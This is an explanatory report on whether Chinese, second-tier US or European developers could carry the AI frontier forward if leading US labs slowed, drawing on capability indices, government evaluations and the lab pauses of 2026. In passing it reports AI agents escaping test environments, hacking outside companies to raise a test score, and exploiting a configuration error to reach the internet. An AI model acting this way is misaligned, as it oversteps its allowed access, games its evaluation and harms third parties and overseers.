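# Whether any follower could carry the AI frontier forward if leading US labs slowed

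## What it means for a follower to carry the frontier forward

Three US companies build the world's most capable general-purpose AI systems: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI research arm is Google DeepMind. The *frontier* is the highest level of general capability any developer has reached by a given date, and a *follower* is any developer behind it. Some followers are American, chiefly Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Others are abroad, mainly in China, where the best known include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

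If the leading US labs slowed down, a follower might advance the frontier at the same speed, advance it more slowly, or catch up and then stall. Which of these happens matters because the usual reason for slowing down is to gain time for safety work. A slowdown would gain little time if a follower built the same systems on the original schedule, but much more if no follower could.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026, and the reply

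Proposals to pause AI development go back at least to a 2023 open letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

The summer of 2026 changed the discussion. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading labs, Meta and some smaller companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that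 can slow automated model development* (2026). The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

In September Amodei went further and called for the slowdown itself. He argued that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors (*recursive self-improvement*), and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that OpenAI's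 chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk both agreed that development needed to slow, though Altman added that progress would remain rapid. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was proposing legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, while still calling a pause infeasible and undesirable.

House Speaker Mike Johnson quickly replied that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", though he added that companies were free to slow themselves down (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). President Trump took the same position, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

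Amodei shares the fear behind these replies. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and asks for tighter controls on chip sales to China and on the copying of US models. He and Trump therefore agree that losing the lead would be bad, but they disagree about how much the United States can slow down before that happens, which is largely a question of fact.

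### The argument as premises

Politicians usually put the case in a sentence. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said that "every month counts", a remark that 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* sets beside the wider claim that the United States cannot slow because China won't. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Followers are close behind the leading labs.
2. Followers have, or can get, what frontier work requires: chips, money and researchers.
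3. Followers' progress does not depend on having a leader to learn from.
4. Followers would keep going at full speed while the leaders held back.

If all four hold, some follower takes the lead before long.

*How far behind Chinese, open-weight and European developers are* covers the evidence on how close those followers are, and *Whether second-tier US developers could take the lead* does the same for American firms. Three sections cover the inputs: *Who has enough computing power to train a frontier model*, *How much Chinese and European firms can spend* and *Where the researchers are and where they would go*. *How a follower's speed changes once the leader slows* covers dependence on the leader, and two historical sections follow it.

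From here on, this report assumes the fourth premise, that followers would keep going. The premise is open to dispute. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, allows that China might follow an American slowdown because it too wants AI development to be safe. But a slowdown is hardest to justify if followers continue at full speed, so an argument for it that holds under this assumption would also hold if they slowed down.

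A follower can be close to the leader because it is nearly as good at research, or because it learns from whatever the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream and keeps pace with far less energy. Followers benefit from leaders' work through *diffusion*, which includes *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), published techniques, efficiency gains that US labs have already proven, cheaper versions of the same training material, and theft. If diffusion explains most of a follower's closeness, then a small gap is poor evidence that the follower could keep advancing without the leader.

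The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that the leaders could not speed up again in time. The AI Futures Project expects that they could, and that US labs would return to full speed if Chinese dominance became imminent. For that to work, a government would have to know how capable the best foreign models were, including unreleased ones, and act within weeks or months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay generally favourable to slowing down, lists an accidental loss of the lead among the objections it has to answer.

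The case for a treaty rests on the same premises as the case against slowing. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, points out that people think a slowdown needs coordination with China because they think China might otherwise overtake the United States. If China could not, the United States would have much less need to wait for an agreement.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers train a large language model in a data centre full of specialised AI chips, linked so that they can work on one calculation together. The model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and other data, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is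 awkward to use.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program or proving a theorem, and an automatic check or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage needs many tasks with reliable scoring, which developers call environments. Good environments are expensive to build, but a follower that can buy or imitate ones already in use avoids much of the expense.

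Before and between large training runs, researchers train and compare smaller models to test their many ideas about model design, data and training methods. Most of these ideas fail. A developer that wants to go beyond the frontier has to run these experiments itself, whereas it could skip many of them if it only wanted to match an existing model, because the leader's success would already have shown which broad approaches work.

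Computing power, or *compute*, limits how large a model a developer can train, how many attempts the model can make in reinforcement learning, and how many experiments can run at once. It also limits *inference*, the running of finished models, both for customers and for the developer's own research. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, and Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic lobbies for chip controls on its Chinese competitors, so it has an interest in ranking compute first. Parrack gives a separate reason to expect compute to matter more over time. As AI systems take over research work, adding chips has the same effect as adding researchers, so a country's research capacity begins to depend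 on how many chips it has.

Compute has diminishing returns. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more of it. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute produces the same gain. A lab that gives up half its compute then loses about 30% of one such step (the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30), and a lab that gives up nine tenths loses one whole step. Leaders could therefore give up a large share of their chips and fall back less than one might expect. By the same arithmetic, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips is one step behind, not ten times worse. This arithmetic covers only single training runs. A developer with fewer chips also tests fewer ideas each month, which slows its progress further.

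### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Judging whether one developer is behind another requires a scale. A single test, or *benchmark*, is a poor scale over long periods because strong models eventually all score near 100% on an easy one and weak models all score near zero on a hard one, which hides the differences between them. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

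The method is similar to scoring a school exam in which pupils sit different papers. Each model has an unknown capability *C*, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of *a*(*C* − *D*). It is near zero when the benchmark is far too hard, one half when capability equals difficulty, and near one when the benchmark is easy. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the scores it has. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can place two models on the same scale even if they share few tests. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so an ECI of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

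The index has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it combines. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, so the AI Futures Project, which suggests the ECI as a possible yardstick for regulators, wants it to include some private benchmarks. People outside a company also cannot score a model that the company has not made available for testing.

Such a scale gives two measures of distance, which people often confuse. The *capability gap* is the difference in points, and the *lag* is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The lag depends on how fast the leader advanced from that level, but if the leader stopped, the time needed to catch up would depend on the follower's speed. A follower with a six-month lag might therefore need more or less than six months.

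### Drawing level, overtaking and keeping up the pace

If a leader stops 8 points ahead of a follower that gains 1 point a month (the numbers are invented), the follower catches up after 8 months. Until then, it is reproducing capabilities that already exist, and it has finished models to learn from.

Overtaking differs from catching up because the follower has to find the next improvement without an example, and its progress may slow. If the leader gained 1 point a month before it halted and the follower now gains a quarter of a point, the follower still passes the leader and sets the new frontier, but the frontier moves at a quarter of its former pace. Carrying the frontier forward in the strong sense means maintaining the old pace, which requires the follower's own research to be as productive as the leader's was.

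Which of these outcomes matters depends on what one fears. Johnson's worry about losing an edge comes true as soon as a Chinese developer draws level. The worry that an authoritarian state will be first to build some decisive system comes true only if a follower overtakes the US labs. The claim that a slowdown gains no time is true only under the strong form, because under any weaker form the most advanced systems would arrive later than they would without a slowdown. An argument for one of these does not establish the others, so showing that China would catch up does not show what it would do next.

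### Who slows, and by how much

The think tank IFP observes that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies. A follower's prospects depend most on which companies join a slowdown and whether they stop or only ease off.

In the smallest slowdown, one of the three leading labs slows alone. The other two then lead, so no follower has to catch up. (Individual labs did pause some of their work in 2026; see *What happens when one leading lab slows alone*.) In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow without some assurance that the other won't exploit it.

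If all three leading labs slow together, the best-placed followers may be American. A voluntary pact binds only its members, so Meta or xAI could stay outside and carry on. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, and he has suggested waivers from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in AP's report that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind such a waiver.

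A federal law could bind every US firm, leaving only developers abroad to carry the frontier forward. If the law applied only to companies already at the frontier, second-tier US firms would remain free until they reached it.

| Who slows | Other leading US labs | Second-tier US developers | Developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading lab alone | Free to continue | Free to continue | Free to continue |
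| All three leading labs | Slowed | Free to continue | Free to continue |
| Every US firm, under a law | Slowed | Slowed | Free to continue |

Each row can be a halt or a partial slowdown, and the AI Futures Project's proposals include both. Requiring companies to devote all their compute to serving outside customers would halt training. A milder rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

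A follower takes longer to catch a leader that slows down than one that halts. In the invented example above, the follower needed 8 months to reach a halted leader. If the leader instead continues at half a point a month, the follower needs 16 months, and if the leader continues at 1 point a month, the follower never catches up. In general, the time needed is the gap divided by the difference between the two speeds, so even modest progress by the leader delays overtaking a great deal. Amodei relies on something like this when he writes, in a passage that AP quotes, that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" costs little strategic advantage. However, this calculation treats the follower's speed as fixed, and a follower that learns from the leader may slow down when the leader does.

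Some policies that sound like slowdowns would not slow AI development. ChinaTalk considers a rule under which labs keep building at full speed but hold new models back for longer safety tests. The frontier would keep advancing inside the labs, out of public view, while followers would have fewer new models to copy. The true gap could stay the same or widen.

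## How far behind Chinese, open-weight and European developers are

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some headlines give a gap of under 3%, which can still mean the models are half a year apart. European developers are further behind. These figures compare only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out models the leading labs have built but not yet released.

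### The lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. On its index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scored 145.1 in Epoch's table. The first American model to score at least that much was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out on 16 April, so Kimi K2 Thinking was just under seven months behind. The best American model at the time, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.3, about 5 points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking. Twelve days after Moonshot's release, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 and widened the gap to 9 points. Claims that China has caught up or fallen behind often depend on which country released a model most recently.

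The scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0. The lag would be about four months if the true score were at the top of that range, and more than seven if it were at the bottom. Two estimates of the lag that differ by a month or two may therefore be consistent.

A follower's lag in time is its gap in points divided by the frontier's pace. At 14 points a year, roughly the pace since late 2024, a model seven points behind is half a year behind. Epoch AI finds that the frontier's pace nearly doubled in April 2024. At the older pace, the same seven points would have meant a lag of almost a year. So a follower's lag in months can shrink just because the leaders have sped up, even if the follower is no closer to them in capability.

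Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lagged the closed frontier by four months on average, or 8 points. An estimate from October 2025 put the lag at three months and about 7 points. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, and the best Chinese model is at least as good as the best Chinese open-weight one, so early 2026 was probably one of the periods when China was closest to the frontier on this index.

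A four-month lag seems too short for an 8-point gap, which equals about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. This is probably because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose a single release raises the best American score from 145 to 153, and a follower later reaches 146. The follower has passed the old record, so a simple dating rule counts its lag from the release of the 153-point model, even though it is still 7 points behind that model. The lag then looks shorter than the distance left to cover. If the leaders halted, the follower would still have to make up the points, so the 8-point gap is a better guide to catch-up time than the four-month lag.

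### What the US government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's method resembles Epoch's but is simpler, because it assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI fitted it to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

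DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Among American models, V4 Pro most resembled GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested something different, namely that V4 Pro was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as a selection of CAISI's scores shows:

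| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
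| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it in the first three rows, but 14 to 17 points behind in the last three. A developer that reports mainly tests like the first three will therefore look nearly level. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it fixed its set of tests before seeing the scores, which makes it less likely that it chose tests to favor one outcome. The result still depends on CAISI's decision to weight the five subjects equally, and more weight on mathematics would have produced a shorter lag.

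Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On PortBench it scored about 42%, well below Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

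### Cybersecurity

Governments have tested hacking ability more closely than most other skills, because an open-weight model with dangerous abilities cannot be recalled. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a model from five months earlier. The institute also tested whether the models could break into simulated company networks by themselves. Breaking into one of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only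 as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. The open-weight models were therefore further behind on longer tasks, although the institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

The narrowing may not have lasted. UK AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch used different tests, so the two results do not show that the lag grew again, but they give no sign that it kept shrinking.

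In December, 80,000 Hours expected China to need some more months to produce a model as good as Mythos. If that is right, China's lag behind that model had already passed eight months and was still growing.

### How 2.7% and seven months can describe the same models

The best-known claim that China has almost caught up comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. It put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of ByteDance's score.

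That percentage has little meaning because Arena ratings work like chess ratings, where only the differences matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction of how often voters prefer one model to another. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point gap means that voters prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Percentages are also misleading on Epoch's index, where a model seven points behind a frontier of 150 is less than 5% behind in score but about six months behind in time.

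Votes also understate the differences between models because people mostly ask questions that several good models can answer well, so they choose based on tone and layout, or almost at random. A model that can work alone for hours on a difficult program gets little credit for it. Bloomberg Businessweek had a similar problem when it asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop, an experiment described in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Most of them produced a fully working site. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99, but the test could not show which model was more capable.

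Part of the apparent fall to Stanford's 2.7% comes from a change of units. The Next Web contrasts that figure with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the earlier gaps were on benchmarks and the 2.7% is a ratio of Arena ratings. Stanford's comparison of open and closed models does not have this problem, and that gap grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. As late as October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a Chinese gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record".

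### Kimi K3 and the months after it

The strongest evidence that China was catching up quickly came on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Fable 5, the strongest of the three, on 12.

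K3 also scored high in independent tests. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from several benchmarks, it got 57 points, three fewer than Fable 5 and slightly more than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It did especially well on multi-step office tasks. In *Kimi and Xi*, a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk said that K3 had shattered the illusion that the United States was pulling away.

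*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time between its release and that of the first closed model with at least the same index score. By that rule, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June. K3 was about a month behind, because its match is Fable 5, which was on the index by mid-June. Had K3 scored 55 instead of 57, its match would have been GPT-5.5, from April, and the lag would have been about three months. Since a two-point difference in score would triple the lag, the one-month figure is weak evidence that China had caught up.

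K3 also trailed by more on harder tests. CAISI and UK AISI ran it on the 32-step network attack, and TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average. That was progress in a month, as GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5.

Only scores from the same version of the Intelligence Index are comparable, and Artificial Analysis keeps changing the index. Later scores look much worse for China, even for models that haven't changed. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 60 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. Under version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) was using by June, they scored 55 and 44, so the gap grew from 8 points to 11. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had tied in April with MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, as the best open-weight model. K2.6 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 then and 12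 points behind under the new version.

In the latest comparison, from late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47. The 18-point gap partly reflects better American models and partly new tests on which Chinese models do poorly, including one for how often a model makes things up. The article says the lag could grow to nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and US labs had made their models harder to copy. The measurement it cites, from Epoch, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

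In December, 80,000 Hours estimated the lag at six and a half months and ChinaTalk at six to seven, both close to Epoch's long-run average. Kimi K3 seems to have come close to the American labs' models before those labs moved ahead again, much as they had after earlier Chinese releases.

### What makes the lag look shorter or longer

Epoch dates a model by its public release. ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make the true lag about nine months. The adjustment is the writer's own estimate, and nobody outside the companies can check it. At 14 points a year, two months of progress is a little over 2 points.

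Unreleased models matter more when judging the effects of a slowdown than when ranking developers. If the leading labs halt, a follower takes the frontier only when it passes their best internal model, but it may seem to have done so when it passes their best public one. The hidden part of the lead can also change unnoticed. If a leading lab releases its models sooner, the gap between public models grows even though the lab is no further ahead.

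Tuning models to well-known benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter if followers do it more than American developers. Training on problems that resemble a public test, or on the test problems themselves if they have ended up in the training data, raises the score more than the underlying ability. CAISI's results suggest that followers do this more, since both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 looked weaker on its unpublished software test than on public ones. However, this evidence covers only two models, and a real weakness on unfamiliar kinds of work would produce the same pattern.

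Evaluators who run open-weight models on their own machines may set them up badly, which can make Chinese models look worse than they are. CAISI checked for such errors by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. It also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. These effects are probably smaller than the differences in the table above, but they could shift an estimated lag by some weeks.

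The gap varies by task, which a single number doesn't show. There is almost no gap on mathematics and science questions, partly because the best models now score above 90% and have little room to differ. Epoch found a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning, which it tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In written testimony to a US House committee in April, Chan said that American models kept a clear lead in long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

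Software is the hardest area to judge and probably the most important, because a model that programs well can help build its successor. ChinaTalk's writer thinks China is closest to the United States in multi-step coding, and Kimi K3's results on multi-step office work fit that view. On PortBench, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Chinese models may be strong at the kinds of programming their developers can train them on and weaker at new tasks. If so, the published coding scores overstate how much these models would help with original research.

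### Europe

Europe's strongest candidate is the French company Mistral. Its Mistral Large 4 model scores 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, according to a breakdown by Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language models. It scores 40.6 on knowledge work, its best area, but only 18.9 on coding and 13.0 on science, the two areas closest to AI research.

The November scores for Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro probably come from the same version of Artificial Analysis's method, because the company had changed it shortly before. Tom's Hardware does not name the version. If the scores do share a version, Mistral's model is 21 points behind the best Chinese model, 39 behind the best American one, and only 6 ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which is small enough for people to run on their own machines.

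Epoch's index allows an older comparison without that doubt. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, when o3 stood at 146.8. At 14 points a year, that 12-point gap is about ten months. Mistral was also behind China, since DeepSeek's R1 had reached 139.3 in January. The ten-month figure is rough, because Medium 3 was not Mistral's largest kind of model and Epoch's range for its score is wide (124.9 to 136.5). Still, both comparisons put Europe well behind China, and neither suggests that a European developer would be the first to reach the American frontier if it halted.

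### What a lag cannot show

On Epoch's index, the frontier rose from about 126 in March 2023, with GPT-4, to 154 in November 2025. Chinese models stayed within 14 months of the frontier throughout, so they must have improved at roughly the American pace. That pace might not continue if the leader halted. If it did, a developer 8 points behind and gaining 14 points a year would catch up in about seven months and then carry on at the same speed.

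The projection assumes that Chinese developers would have improved as fast on their own, but they may have relied heavily on diffusion. Epoch's lag measurements can't show which is true, because they include no long period in which the American labs stopped producing better models for others to learn from. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the lag would be roughly twice as long without diffusion, an estimate examined in *How a follower's speed changes once the leader slows*.

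## What happens when one leading lab slows alone

If one leading US lab slowed alone, another developer would probably reach its level within months. Other developers matched every record that OpenAI set on the Epoch Capabilities Index between early 2024 and mid-2026, typically after about three and a half months. It is less clear that the frontier would then keep moving at the same speed, because those developers were learning from OpenAI the whole time.

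### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score on the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for nearly as long. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks.

Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists 17 records, of which OpenAI set 12, Anthropic three and Google two. The lead passed from one company to another only nine times, because OpenAI often replaced its own model, and OpenAI held the lead for about three quarters of the period. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the 17 records as the lead changing hands 17 times, which makes the contest sound more even than it was. Epoch also counts any increase, however small, as a record. OpenAI's o3-pro, for example, beat its o3 by less than half a point.

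### Removing one lab from the record

One way to estimate how much a lab contributes is to remove its models from the data and measure how long it took another lab to reach the same scores. The September table allows this because it includes models that never held the record. For example, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 130 days. A list of record-holders alone would leave out R1 and overstate some delays, showing no match for o1-preview until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than six months later.

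| Lab removed | Its model | Released | First model from another developer to score as high | Days until matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
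| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | None by mid-August | More than 65 |

The longest delay since GPT-4, 216 days for o3, is also the least certain. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, and the two models are tied in an earlier edition of Epoch's scores. GPT-5.4 Pro's delay also changes, from 84 days in the earlier edition to 96 in the later one. Differences of a few weeks between rows of the table therefore mean little.

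Removing OpenAI would have lowered the frontier most around the end of 2024. Its o1 scored 142.7, while the best model from any other lab, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. That 7.5-point gap is almost as large as the one between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. By mid-August 2026, removing OpenAI would not have changed the top score, because Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest score.

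Anthropic's absence would have mattered less on this measure. No model had matched Fable 5 by the end of the table, but it scored only 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. Google's two records lasted 16 and 23 days before OpenAI passed them.

This test assumes that every other lab would have released the same models on the same dates, which is surely wrong. Some rivals would have been slower without OpenAI's models to copy. They might also have been faster in other ways, since OpenAI would not have been competing with them for customers, chips and researchers. A lab also has less reason to hurry out a finished model if nobody is ahead, so some of the delays might have been longer even if the research had gone just as well.

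### What OpenAI's o1 changed

The test is least reliable when the missing lab would have had an important new idea. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. By late February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its last major model of the older kind, the trend for reasoning models was about 8 points higher, which is more than a year of progress at the older pace.

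Three rivals copied the method within six months of o1-preview. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, Google released a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about five weeks later.

Those dates show how long rivals took once OpenAI had demonstrated that the method worked, but not how long they would have taken to find it themselves. If Google or Anthropic was close to the same idea, OpenAI's absence might have delayed the frontier by a few months. If neither was close, the frontier might have kept advancing at about 6 points a year for much longer. The scores can't show which would have happened, because OpenAI did release o1.

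But not all of the acceleration came from o1. Epoch's earlier analysis dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Labs were also training with more computing power over the same years, which would have raised scores anyway.

Losing one lab would therefore usually delay the frontier by a few months, but the delay could be much longer if that lab was about to make the next advance of this kind. Nobody can predict which lab will make that advance. The two other leading labs reduce the risk, since both have large research programmes and could make the discovery instead.

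### What rivals did during the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work in 2026, which gave their rivals an opportunity. In the earliest case, Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic.

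Epoch's scores fit that account. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro during those months, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was less than a point ahead when it came out in June. OpenAI had probably begun work on both models before it knew about the delay, so it may have carried on as planned. Anthropic also delayed only the release and may not have slowed its research.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Anthropic also paused some of its training environments that summer. Their rivals kept releasing models, with new ones from Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google and DeepSeek in the first half of August. The best of these, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1, more than 5 points below Fable 5.

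Even so, some observers thought the whole frontier had slowed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, though he noted that the labs had no formal agreement. By then Fable 5 had held the record for ten weeks, a little longer than usual. But most of that time had passed before August, so OpenAI's pause cannot explain much of it.

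OpenAI paused training again around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause and Sonnet 5.5 six days later.

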